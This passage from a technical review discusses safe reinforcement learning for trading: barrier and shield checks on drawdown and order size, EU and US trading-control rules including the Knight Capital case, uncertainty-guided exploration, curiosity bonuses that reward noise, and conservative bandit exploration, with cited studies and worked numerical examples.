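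The barrier condition helps little once the portfolio is below the floor. After the gap in the example, h is −0.028, and with α = 0.1 it must rise to at least −0.0252 in the next state. Holding cash leaves h unchanged, and holding stock lowers it, because the check assumes that the stock will fall. No allowed action satisfies the condition, so the firm needs a separate rule for this case, such as closing every position and stopping the agent.

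With several assets, the firm also has to decide which bad moves can happen together. Suppose stocks fall 10% on their worst day while bonds gain 2%, and bonds fall 4% on their worst day while stocks gain 1%. If the firm considers only these two cases, an equal mix can lose at most 4%, so a cushion of 2 allows an investment of 50. If it assumes both assets can have their worst day at once, the mix can lose 7% and the limit falls to about 29. Hsieh's numerical example takes the first approach, allowing only pairs of stock and bond returns that occurred on the same day.

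He proved that the cushion rule does at least as well as always investing the same fraction of the account, and his numerical results agree. Over 21, 63 and 252 trading days, the cushion rule had the higher average return at every drawdown limit from 5% to 60%.

### Barriers in portfolio studies

Li, Huang and Tam (2023), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Barrier Functions for Adaptive Risk Management*, describe their method as the first to combine the two techniques for a financial application. Their risk controller adjusts the agent's proposed portfolio using risk estimates based on the covariance of recent returns, relaxing the risk limit in rising markets and tightening it in falling ones. They report better results than well-known reinforcement-learning strategies on real market data, but they do not claim a strict guarantee, because no method can hold portfolio risk below any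 chosen level in every case. Relaxing the limit in a rising market also leaves the portfolio most exposed if that market suddenly crashes.

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) applies a barrier directly to drawdown. The agent first learns to imitate a blend of five trading strategies through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour. It then trains on actual portfolio returns. The barrier check filters its trades in both stages and during testing.

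The check estimates a bad day's return for each stock as its average return over the past 20 days minus one standard deviation. If returns were normally distributed, a stock would do worse than that about one day in six. The assumption is stricter for a whole portfolio because the check assumes every stock has its bad day at once. For 30 equally weighted stocks, each with a daily standard deviation of 1.5% and a correlation of 0.3 with the others, the portfolio would fall by more than 1.5% on about one day in 25. Orra and colleagues also set α to 0.1, which adds a large margin as long as the agent can reach the position the check requires.

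They trained separate agents on 30 stocks from each of four markets, using data from 2010 to 2023, and tested them from January 2024 to September 2025. The agents' results are averages over five training runs:

| Market | Agent's return | Buy-and-hold return | Agent's maximum drawdown | Buy-and-hold maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (Dow Jones) | 54.0% | 30.6% | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| UK (FTSE 100) | 64.2% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 17.3% |
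| India (Sensex) | 34.1% | 16.1% | 15.2% | 15.9% |
| Taiwan (TAIEX) | 106.8% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 33.8% |

The best evidence for the barrier is a test on the Dow stocks, in which removing it raised the maximum drawdown from 18.0% to 25.9% and slightly lowered the return, to 53.0%. This result comes from only one market and one test period.

These results do not show that the barrier enforced its limit. Orra and colleagues tested limits from 5% to 20% separately on the Dow stocks, but they do not state which limit they used for the main results. The drawdown in Taiwan exceeded 20%, the highest limit tested. The check may have been unable to sell fast enough because the agent can trade only a fixed number of shares of each stock per day.

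### When the limits conflict

In *Tail-Safe Hedging*, Zhang (2025) trains an agent to hedge S&P 500 index options and reduce the CVaR of its losses, using trades linked to the index and to its expected volatility. At every step, a *quadratic program*, an optimization problem with a squared objective, finds the allowed trade closest to the agent's proposal, with an adjustment for trading costs. An allowed trade must satisfy the barrier conditions, keep the hedge close to its target, agree in direction with a set of trading signals, and stay within limits on its size and its change from the previous trade.

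Some of these limits can conflict. Suppose the barrier requires the agent to cut a position from 40 to 20 at once, but another limit allows it to sell only 10. Zhang's program permits a breach of the barrier condition, called *slack*, at a heavy penalty, so the agent would sell 10 and remain above the safe level. Zhang's safety theorem applies only when the slack is zero and the barrier includes enough margin to cover errors in predicting the next state.

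Zhang reports no breaches of the hard limits whenever the program found a solution with zero slack, but this follows from how the program works. How often the program needed slack is more informative, and Zhang describes such cases as rare. All the tests used synthetic markets.

In those tests, the full method improved the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes compared with a baseline that used only the quadratic program, while typical results stayed about the same. An agent that maximized average profit with the same check stayed within the hard limits but did not consistently improve the worst outcomes. Limits on individual trades do not make a policy good at avoiding large losses, so they work best with a policy trained to avoid such losses.

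### A shield for order execution

*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) applies a *shield*, a check that corrects actions as the program runs, to an agent selling 100,000 shares over one day. The agent could trade on two simulated exchanges and made a decision every minute. The shield capped its orders at 10% of each exchange's recent volume and stopped it from accepting prices too far below the market. Borjigin and He trained the agent on 4,000 simulated days and tested it on 100 new ones.

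With the shield, the average cost was 2.15 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or $1,075 on a $5 million order. Without it, the cost was 2.05 basis points, or $1,025, and the agent broke a limit 1.7 times a day on average. The difference in cost was not statistically significant. The shielded agent's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.8 basis points compared with 2.5. Selling at a constant rate cost 2.80 basis points.

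The cost of a volume cap depends on how tight it is. Lowering the cap to 5% raised the shielded agent's cost to about 3.5 basis points, while raising it to 50% reduced the cost only to about 1.85. Borjigin and He did not test a market so quiet that the cap would prevent the agent from finishing its order, but they suggest that a person could approve an exception in that case.

The paper's table reports no violations for the shielded agent, but these counts may be unreliable because the table also lists zero violations for a strategy that tried to sell everything at once and made up nearly 100% of one minute's volume. The cap also depends on a forecast, because nobody knows how many shares will trade in the next minute. If 10,000 shares traded recently, the shield allows an order of 1,000. If only 5,000 shares then trade, the order makes up 20% of the volume.

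### What the agent learns from overridden orders

Suppose an agent draws its order size from a normal distribution with a mean of 3,000 shares and a standard deviation of 500, and the check reduces every order above 2,000 to 2,000. About 98% of its proposals then lead to the same order, so the agent hardly explores even though its proposals vary. It also has no reason to prefer a proposal of 2,000 to one of 4,000, because both have the same result.

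Borjigin and He treat the shield as part of the environment, so the agent attributes each result to the order it proposed. This gives a valid estimate of how to improve the combined system of agent and shield. If the agent instead attributes the result to the order actually sent, an ordinary policy-gradient update is incorrect because the agent's distribution doesn't match how often each order is sent. For example, an order of 2,000 shares may be two standard deviations below the mean of that distribution, even though the agent sends that order almost every time.

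When a check overrides an order, Q-learning can record the order actually sent, but it must also exclude forbidden orders when it selects the best next action. Otherwise, its value estimates may depend on an order that the check will never allow and that the agent has never been able to test. An action mask avoids most of these problems if the agent uses the masked probabilities both to choose its actions and to update its policy.

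Another remedy is to penalize the agent for proposing forbidden actions, even though the check stops them. The penalty gives the agent an incentive to move its proposals back toward the allowed range. Borjigin and He make the penalty proportional to the size of the proposed violation, and Orra and colleagues also add a penalty for repeated violations of the barrier condition.

A penalty alone does not make the policy safe. When Borjigin and He turned the check off partway through some test runs, the agent exceeded the cap when doing so appeared advantageous. In one run it sold about 20% of the volume in a busy minute, twice the allowed share. A firm therefore can't remove the check after training just because the agent has stopped breaking the rules.

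The check also limits what the agent can discover. If the firm later raises the cap above 2,000 shares, the agent will have to explore the new range with real money.

### When closing a position is costly

A drawdown barrier can force an agent to sell quickly. In the earlier example, the agent has 40 invested and a cushion of 2. If prices fall 1%, its holding is worth 39.6 and the portfolio 91.6. The cushion is now 1.6, which allows a holding of only 32, so the agent has to sell 7.6, almost a fifth of its position.

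Hsieh's model understates the cost of moving everything into cash. It charges a cost in proportion to the position the agent holds in each period, but nothing for changing that position. The agent can therefore move into cash for free, so it always has a safe action available.

Suppose instead that selling costs 1% of the amount sold. If prices fall by the full 5%, the holding of 40 is worth 38 and the portfolio is exactly at its floor of 90. The agent then has to close the whole position, which costs 0.38 and leaves the portfolio at 89.62, below the floor even though prices stayed within the assumed range. To avoid this, the firm has to allow for the selling cost when it sets the position limit. Each dollar invested can lose 5 cents in the fall and almost another cent in the sale, so the agent can invest at most about 33.6, or 36.5% of the portfolio.

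Delays in selling cost even more. Suppose selling is free, but the agent can sell only half of its remaining position after each step, and prices can fall 5% in every step. The total possible loss is then about 9.5% of the initial holding, so the agent can invest at most 21, or 22.8% of the portfolio. A volume cap like Borjigin and He's, which is meant to limit price impact, can cause such delays and may therefore make a drawdown limit harder to meet.

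Blocking an order can also be dangerous. If a check blocks an option seller's hedging order for being too large, the seller keeps the risk that the order would have reduced. A check therefore has to account for the position that would remain without the order, as well as the order itself.

### Legal limits outside the learner

All these checks are part of the firm's trading software, so a fault in that software can disable them. Securities regulations require further controls, whether or not a firm uses machine learning.

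Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokers must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't rely only on a filter built into a customer's agent.

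Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 sets more detailed requirements for investment firms that use trading algorithms. These firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages they send, and how many times a strategy can repeat the same kind of execution. Once a strategy reaches that repetition limit, the system must shut off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm can override a block on an order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorized it.

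The EU regulation also requires a *kill functionality*, usually called a kill switch, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch by name.

Firms in the EU must also test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. This rule is harder to apply to an agent that changes its policy every night, since many small updates can add up to a very different strategy.

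These controls can stop mistakes that a drawdown limit would miss, such as a program sending the same order thousands of times because it failed to record that the order was filled. They do not replace a drawdown limit, because an agent could lose $1,000 on each of 400 small orders at normal market prices even if every order passed the checks on price and size.

Something similar happened on August 1, 2012 at the US broker Knight Capital, whose order router used no reinforcement learning. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, which the new orders activated by accident. That function no longer checked whether a customer's order had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

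In about 45 minutes, Knight's router received 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not linked that account to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure. Staff made the problem worse when they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

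By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions. A kill switch could have stopped the orders sooner, but it could not have closed the positions Knight already held.

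## Uncertainty estimates as a guide to exploration

A cap on order size applies equally to an order the agent has placed a thousand times and to one it has never tried. An agent that can estimate its uncertainty about each action can treat the two differently, either by directing its trials toward the most uncertain actions or by avoiding them until it has more evidence. Both approaches require an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce, separate from the randomness of market outcomes.

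### Optimism and pessimism

Suppose a trader can choose between two strategies, both with daily returns that have a standard deviation of 1%. Strategy A has averaged 0.05% a day over 1,600 days, and strategy B has averaged zero over 25 days. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of days, which gives these bounds at two standard errors:

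| Strategy | Days of data | Average daily return | Standard error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| B | 25 | 0.00% | 0.20% | −0.40% | 0.40% |

An *optimistic* trader adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and chooses the highest total, so it picks B. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) describes this as a widely used approach to exploration. A *pessimistic* trader subtracts the same amount, an approach used when learning from a fixed dataset, so it picks A. But even after more than six years of data, A's lower bound is only zero, so the pessimistic trader still can't be confident that A makes money.

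An optimistic trader eventually corrects its mistakes, but it can give up a lot of money first. If B keeps averaging zero, its upper bound takes another 375 days to fall to A's 0.10%. If A really earns 0.05% a day, the trader has by then given up about 19% of the capital it traded, compared with trading A. It would give up less if B were much worse, because it would drop B sooner. If B starts losing 0.4% a day, the trader drops it after about 23 days, having given up about 10%. The bonus depends on how much data the trader has, not on how much it can afford to lose.

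These trials are worth their cost only if the trader's own orders affect B's returns. Otherwise, the trader can calculate those returns without trading B.

### How an agent estimates its ignorance

The standard-error formula works for a simple average, but it requires a count of observations, and a neural network that values thousands of market states has no such count for each state. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random weights and are trained on the same task. Their estimates tend to be close together where data are plentiful and far apart where data are scarce. For example, the estimates of five networks might range from $98 to $102 for the cost of a 1,000-share order that the agent has tried 400 times, and from $900 to $2,300 for a 4,000-share order it has tried once. The agent uses the variance of these estimates to measure its uncertainty.

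Small ensembles give erratic estimates of uncertainty. If two networks have independent, normally distributed errors, there is an 11% chance that the measured spread is less than a tenth of the true one. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same errors. If the data contain no crash, all of them may agree on a value that does not account for crashes. Disagreement can also reflect noise as well as gaps in training. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) acknowledges that in tasks with several learning agents, the other agents' random actions and unfamiliar strategies both contribute to disagreement.

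*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times with different subsets. The variance of the predictions approximates the uncertainty of a Bayesian model, but the approximation can be poor. Suppose a network has a single unit that forecasts a 1% return, and dropout switches it off in 10% of the passes. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3% whether the network was trained on 25 days of data or 1,600.

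A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, and updates it with each observation to get a *posterior*. To explore using *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one possible value for each action from its posterior and takes the action with the highest draw.

In the earlier example of two exchanges, the trader's first order at exchange A failed and its order at exchange B filled, so it never returned to A, even though A was better. With Thompson sampling and a prior that treats all fill rates as equally likely, the trader would send its next order to A with probability one sixth. For the two strategies above, Thompson sampling would at first choose strategy B on about 40% of days. If B kept averaging zero, that share would fall to about 19% once B had 400 days of data, and to 8% at 1,600 days.

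In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) also use a Bayesian agent's epistemic uncertainty to guide its exploration. They report that the agent learned efficiently in tasks with rare rewards, long horizons and random outcomes.

### Why a return distribution measures something else

Some agents learn a distribution of future returns, as the distributional critic described earlier does for costs. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) does this for a market maker using C51, a method that assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of return levels. Such a distribution can show that a quote usually earns a little but occasionally loses a lot.

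The width of the distribution of daily returns measures outcome risk, and it does not shrink as data accumulate. For both strategies A and B, an accurate distribution has a standard deviation of 1%. With 25 days of data, the estimated shape may be badly wrong, but one cannot detect the error from the distribution alone.

The same limitation affects the method that Bacoyannis and colleagues discuss. This method ranks actions by their *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment a client would accept in place of an uncertain one, which is lower for actions with more variable outcomes. Since A and B have the same daily variability, the method deducts the same amount from both, even though the trader has 64 times as much data on A.

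The distinction matters more over longer periods, because an error in the estimated average repeats every day while random gains and losses partly cancel. Over one day, B's outcome risk is 1% and the effect of the trader's ignorance is 0.2%. Over 250 days, these grow to about 16% and 50%, respectively.

An agent can measure both outcome risk and its own ignorance by training an ensemble of return distributions. The width of each distribution estimates the risk, and the differences between distributions estimate the ignorance. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a method of this kind, but warns that existing ways of measuring uncertainty in reinforcement learning lack theoretical soundness and convergence guarantees, although they succeed in practice.

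### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

A trader with a loss limit can use optimism and pessimism together. It rules out every action whose cost might exceed the limit, then chooses the remaining action with the highest possible reward. Suppose the limit on expected cost is $1,100 a day, and the ± figures are one standard error:

| Position | Estimated profit | Estimated cost | Upper bound on profit | Upper bound on cost | Lower bound on cost |
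|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $600 ± 50 | $700 ± 50 | $700 | $800 | $600 |
| Medium | $800 ± 200 | $900 ± 90 | $1,200 | $1,080 | $720 |
| Large | $900 ± 500 | $1,000 ± 300 | $1,900 | $1,600 | $400 |

A trader that is optimistic about both profit and cost takes the large position, even though there is a 37% chance that its expected cost is above the limit. A trader that is pessimistic about both takes the small position, because its lower bound on profit is $500, compared with $400 for the medium position and −$100 for the large one. The combined rule picks the medium position, which lets the trader learn something with only about a 1% chance of exceeding the limit.

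Under the combined rule, the agent never tries the large position unless trials of other positions reduce its uncertainty about the large position's cost. Those trials can help if the agent has a model that links the costs of different positions, such as a formula for price impact. If the agent estimates each position's cost separately, it will never try the large one.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' 2021 exploration method applies the pessimistic half of this rule. Whenever a conservative estimate of an action's cost exceeds the limit, the agent draws another action. Another option is to restrict optimism to a list of permitted actions. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity networks, uses an agent that considers only feasible actions, many of them close to the current policy's choice. The agent picks the action with the highest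 sum of average return and an uncertainty bonus, whose weight falls as training proceeds.

### Optimism about both under a CVaR limit

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address the opposite problem, an agent too cautious to find a good policy. They build on Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which learns a distribution of future costs and uses a Lagrangian multiplier to limit CVaR. Their version, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), adds a second policy that the agent uses only to explore. At each step, it does the following:

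1. It calculates an upper bound on reward by adding a multiple of the disagreement between two value estimates to their average.
2. It calculates a lower bound on CVaR in the same way, using an ensemble of two or five cost distributions and subtracting the disagreement.
3. It moves the average action of the current policy toward higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost. The size of this move has a limit, which shrinks to zero over the course of training.

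The weight on cost also changes at each step. It equals the learned multiplier minus the room left under the limit, or zero if that is negative. Suppose the limit is 10, the average CVaR estimate is 11, the disagreement is 2, and the multiplier is 0.8. The optimistic estimate is 11 − 2 = 9, which leaves room of 1, so the weight falls to zero. A pessimistic estimate of 13 would have raised it to 3.8. Uncertainty about cost can therefore lead ORAC to disregard cost when it explores.

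McCarthy and colleagues first tested ORAC in a maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always cost 4. The short one earned more reward and usually cost 2, but 20 when a guard was present. The cost limit of 5 applied to the worst 5% of episodes. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's average cost was 4.7, so a limit of 5 on average cost would have permitted it.

WCSAC found the long route in 9 of 20 training runs, 6 where the chance of a guard was 15% and 3 where it was 10%. ORAC found it in 18 of 20 and took fewer steps on average. A method that limited only average cost never settled on the long route. McCarthy and colleagues also placed a small extra reward in one corner to encourage agents to explore in that direction.

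The benefits were smaller elsewhere. Two simulated navigation tasks set a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes. ORAC met the limit in both tasks (8.9 and 9.6), while WCSAC met it in one (8.7) and exceeded it in the other (11.9). When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes instead, both methods exceeded it in the harder task, ORAC at 12.7 and WCSAC at 11.4. These differences are mostly within the variation between training runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use, both methods met the limit and ORAC's average reward was about 8% better.

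McCarthy and colleagues point out that ORAC aims for a safe final policy but does not guarantee safety during learning. While it learns the maze, every trip past the guard takes it to four times the safety limit. A trading agent that learned this way in a live account would pay for such violations with real money. None of the tests involved a market.

### Bonuses that reward noise

Some agents explore without estimating their ignorance directly. They receive a *curiosity bonus* for prediction errors, which tend to be large in unfamiliar conditions. But *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) points out that errors also come from random outcomes, missing information, models that are too simple and training that fails to find the best fit. Only errors from a lack of data make a useful bonus. An agent rewarded for all errors could spend its time watching coin flips or television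 static, which is known as the *noisy-TV problem*.

Markets have a lot of this kind of noise. In an earlier example, an order of 1,000 shares lowered the price by 10 cents amid 30 cents of ordinary price movement. An agent that knows this effect exactly still has an average squared error of 900 squared cents. If it wrongly believes the effect is zero, the error rises to 1,000, so 90% of its bonus comes from noise.

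Suppose the agent can also trade in a quieter hour with only 10 cents of noise, where it has not yet learned about a similar 10-cent effect. Its average squared error there is 200. A curiosity bonus would still send it to the volatile hour, even if it had nothing left to learn there. An agent that predicts its own profit could also increase its bonus by borrowing to take a larger position, since a position five times as large produces squared errors 25 times as large.

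Rewarding an agent for exploring rarely visited states only partly keeps it away from random ones. In a grid with both predictable and random cells, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that a bonus for raw prediction error failed completely. A bonus for rarely visited cells worked better, but late in training the agent still spent about 41% of its time outside the predictable region.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to predict both the next state and the variance of the noise around it. The exploration bonus is the squared prediction error minus the predicted variance. In the trading example, accurate noise predictions would reduce the average bonus to zero in the volatile hour and to 100 in the quiet one, so the agent would explore the quiet hour, where it could learn. In simulated rooms where the agent could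 switch on a source of noise, an agent using this method kept exploring, while one using an ordinary curiosity bonus largely failed to.

However, the network has to learn from the same errors how much noise to expect. If it attributes all 200 squared cents in the quiet hour to noise, the bonus disappears before the agent has learned anything. But if it predicts a standard deviation of 1% and the price suddenly crashes by 5%, the agent earns a large bonus for being in the market that day.

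*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards improvement in predictions instead. A second network estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update, and the bonus is that estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Pure noise gives no lasting bonus because the predictions don't improve. Hou and colleagues prove that the expected form of this bonus is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information, under assumptions that include normally distributed noise.

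They tested the method in a simulated car task with and without an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The figures are the shares of possible states that each agent visited:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

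When Hou and colleagues added noise, the improvement bonus lost the least coverage. The ensemble explored more than the bonus without noise and came within six percentage points of it with noise, a gap that could easily be chance with only five runs per method.

In a market, a trader's predictions may improve too little for the change to be measured quickly. Learning the full 10-cent effect lowers a trader's average squared error in the volatile hour from 1,000 to 900. Detecting that drop at two standard errors would take about 650 orders, while detecting the price effect itself would take about 36. A trader that already has a formula for price impact can therefore learn faster by estimating its coefficients directly.

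### Uncertainty estimates in *Trading Confidence*

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Confidence*, gave a trading agent three uncertainty estimates as extra inputs, alongside prices and technical indicators:

- *Distributional uncertainty* measures how unfamiliar current market data are. One network forecasts prices, and a second tries to reconstruct the original data from the first one's internal representation. A large reconstruction error suggests unfamiliar data. Some versions give more weight to the data that matter most for the forecast.
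- *Epistemic uncertainty* is the variance of the price forecasts under Monte Carlo dropout.
- *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from a vote. Another network forecasts the next three closing prices, and four indicators calculated from them each point up, down or neither way. The result is 1 if at least three point up, −1 if at least three point down, and 0 otherwise.

The four indicators' vote is a poor measure of randomness. Its value distinguishes a predicted rise from a predicted fall, so it gives the agent a trend forecast as well as an indication of uncertainty. The indicators also use the same price forecasts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the trend is real.

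Lin and colleagues tested the agent on five US stock indices during the recessions of 1990–91, 2001, 2007–09 and 2020. Three indices lacked data for the first recession, so there were 17 tests. Each test covered the last 70% of a recession, after training on earlier data that included the previous recession. They trained every agent with five random seeds and averaged the resulting actions.

The agent with all three estimates had an average return of 21.67% and an average Sharpe ratio of 1.50. Without them, the same PPO algorithm had an average return of 3.23% and an average Sharpe ratio of 0.23, and a rule based on a standard statistical forecast lost 22.08%. The vote alone raised the average Sharpe ratio to about 1.2, and dropout alone raised it to about 1.1. Since the vote includes a trend forecast, some of the improvement may have come from better predictions of direction.

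The 17 tests also amount to little more than four separate episodes, because US stock indices tend to rise and fall together. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, and an annual Sharpe ratio measured over 70% of that time has a standard error of about 3, far larger than most of the differences between agents.

Adding the uncertainty estimates as inputs did not consistently reduce losses. The ordinary PPO agent had a smaller maximum drawdown in at least 9 of the 17 tests. On the Nasdaq index in 2007–09, the ordinary agent lost 0.34% with a drawdown of 0.60%, while the agent with all three estimates gained 41.44% with a drawdown of 22.46%. A firm with a 10% drawdown limit would have had to stop the second agent partway through.

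### Whether the estimates direct trials

An uncertainty estimate guides exploration only if it leads the agent to try something in order to learn. The estimates in *Trading Confidence* don't do this directly. The agent receives no bonus for uncertainty, and PPO learns to use the extra inputs in whatever way raises the agent's reward. In the example Lin and colleagues show, the agent often took smaller positions when uncertainty was high. It also didn't need to explore for information, because it trained on historical index prices.

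*FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to reduce exposure. Its agent trades cryptocurrency futures with up to five times its own capital. It has several policies for different market conditions, and a network for each condition scores how familiar recent market data look. When every score is too low, the agent opens no new position and closes an existing one only if that trade has fallen more than 5% from its peak. During training, the agent uses ε-greedy exploration, so the familiarity scores don't affect which actions it tries.

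In six-month tests on four cryptocurrencies, this caution had mixed effects. On bitcoin, the agent returned 76.9% with a maximum drawdown of 23.5%, while the next most profitable of the 12 alternatives returned 33.4% with a drawdown of 42.6%. On DOT, the agent returned 18.4% with a drawdown of 21.9%, while the most profitable alternative returned 220.4% with a drawdown of 32.4%.

The CTRACE policy in *Adaptive Execution* uses a measure of uncertainty for a third purpose, to decide when to update its estimates. It doesn't use that measure to choose more informative orders.

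Thompson sampling chooses what an agent tries by sampling from a posterior. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of it to decide how much each of several pre-trained policies should trade, and a market maker can learn from such trials. *Improving Portfolio Optimization Results with Bandit Networks* (2024) uses Thompson sampling to build portfolios from S&P stocks. The posterior also affects which assets this agent tries, but a price taker doesn't need such trials to learn.

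*Ensemble RL through Classifier Models* (2025), another trading study, describes earlier methods that use ensemble variance in opposite ways. One explores actions with high variance, while another, which learns from fixed data, avoids them. A trading agent described as "uncertainty-aware" may therefore either seek or avoid actions whose estimates are uncertain.

### Calibration when the market changes

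An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if the ranges it gives contain the true value as often as they should. A trader can check a forecast of daily returns by counting how many returns fall outside the predicted range. An estimate of ignorance is much harder to check, because the trader never observes a strategy's true average return. For strategy B, ignorance raises the standard deviation of tomorrow's forecast error only from 1% to 1.02%. Telling those two figures apart would take about 5,100 trading days of forecasts, or 20 years.

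When the market changes, an estimate can become less accurate even as its bounds narrow. Suppose strategy A's true average return drops from 0.05% to −0.05% a day after the first 1,600 days. After 250 days at the new average, the trader has lost 12.5% of the capital it traded. But the average over the whole record is still 0.036%, with bounds of −0.01% and 0.08%. The true value is well outside that range, which has narrowed since the change because the formula treats every new day as further evidence about the same average. An ensemble can be wrong in a similar way if all its networks were trained on data from the old market.

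Discounted Thompson sampling, which *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* uses, adapts to change by gradually reducing the weight of older results. If the agent multiplies its past counts of successes and failures by 0.99 after every round, those counts never carry more weight than 100 rounds of results. The posterior also widens for policies the agent hasn't used lately, so the agent eventually tries them again. *Improving Portfolio Optimization Results with Bandit Networks* combines a discounted record with a separate window of recent results.

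Forgetting old data makes it harder to identify a good strategy. With 100 days' worth of evidence, the standard error of A's average return is 0.1%, so the lower bound is −0.15% even if A still earns 0.05% a day. The bound reaches zero only after 1,600 days' worth of evidence. A pessimistic trader that forgets fast enough to notice a change within months could therefore never establish that A is profitable.

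Detectors of unfamiliar data can react sooner because they don't need to wait for profits or losses. In the bitcoin test by Qin and colleagues, the cautious policy was in control most of the time, and its share grew as the test moved further from the training period. This suggests that the agent detected the market drifting away from its training data, but it doesn't show that the threshold was right. In *Trading Confidence*, the indicators failed to agree nearly twice as often in recessions. This also shows a response to changed conditions, but not that the response was calibrated.

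These detectors can also miss a change. Suppose rising prices used to predict further gains and now predict losses. The price patterns may look the same as before, so a detector that measures only how familiar they are will not flag them. The change appears only in the returns that follow, and by then the agent may already have traded on the old relationship.

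## Paying for exploration from a loss budget

Even good uncertainty estimates can't make every trial safe, so a firm also has to decide how much it is willing to lose on trials that go wrong. In *conservative exploration*, the agent covers these losses from its earnings. It may depart from its baseline policy only if, even in a bad case, its total reward stays above a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned.

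### Saving up for a trial

The rule is simplest in a bandit problem, where the agent makes the same kind of choice repeatedly and nothing carries over from one round to the next. Let r(a) be the expected reward of action a, b the baseline action and α the tolerated shortfall. The agent's actions must satisfy

r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · r(b) in every round t.

Suppose the baseline earns $10 a day, the tolerated shortfall is 10%, and an untested strategy might lose $50 in a day. The agent's total must then never fall below $9 times the number of days. If it trades the baseline for t − 1 days and runs its first trial on day t, it needs

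10(t − 1) − 50 ≥ 9t.

This first holds on day 60. By then the agent has earned $590, and a loss of $50 would leave it at the floor of $540. In general, if the baseline earns μ a day and a trial may lose L, the first trial can happen on day (L + μ)/(αμ). In this example, a tolerance of 5% would delay the first trial to day 120, and a tolerance of 20% would bring it forward to day 30.

If the trial loses the full $50, the agent has to wait another 60 days for the next one. But after a long good run, the rule allows much larger trials. An agent that has averaged $12 a day for 1,000 days has $12,000, and its floor for the next day is $9,009. It could risk the $2,991 difference in one trial, which is almost 300 days of baseline profit. A drawdown limit would protect more of those gains.

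The rule also applies to expected rewards, not actual ones. If the baseline's daily profit has a standard deviation of $100, 60 days of baseline trading alone has a 47% chance of earning less than $540.

### Why early algorithms waited too long

The agent has to estimate the expected rewards of the actions it has tried. Standard algorithms first select the action with the highest optimistic estimate, then check the rule using a pessimistic estimate. If the action fails the check, they play the baseline. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that these algorithms often stay with the baseline far longer than necessary. In a simulation, a version that could check the rule using the true expected rewards had almost the same regret as an algorithm with no such rule, so most of the regret added by the rule came from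 loose estimates.

Suppose an agent has tried 16 different actions once each and earned $30 on average, with noise of $40 per trial. If it subtracts two standard errors from each result separately, it counts an average loss of $50 per trial, or $800 in total. But the errors partly cancel when the results are added. The total is $480, and two standard errors of that total are $320, so the agent could safely count a gain of $160.

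The algorithm CLUCB2 uses this second calculation, with a somewhat larger margin. It also considers every action that passes the check, instead of returning to the baseline when its first choice fails. In the earlier example, a smaller trial that might lose only $5 could run on day 15. Caution adds a term to CLUCB2's regret bound that does not grow with the number of rounds. This term is roughly proportional to 1/(αμ)², so halving the tolerated shortfall about quadruples it.

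Garcelon and colleagues also consider a rule that applies only at set checkpoints, because a manager may review results every few days. If the first review is on day 60, the agent can run its $50 trial on day 1 and spend the next 59 days earning the money back. The agent learns sooner but takes the loss before it has any profits to cover it.

### When a trial changes the starting point

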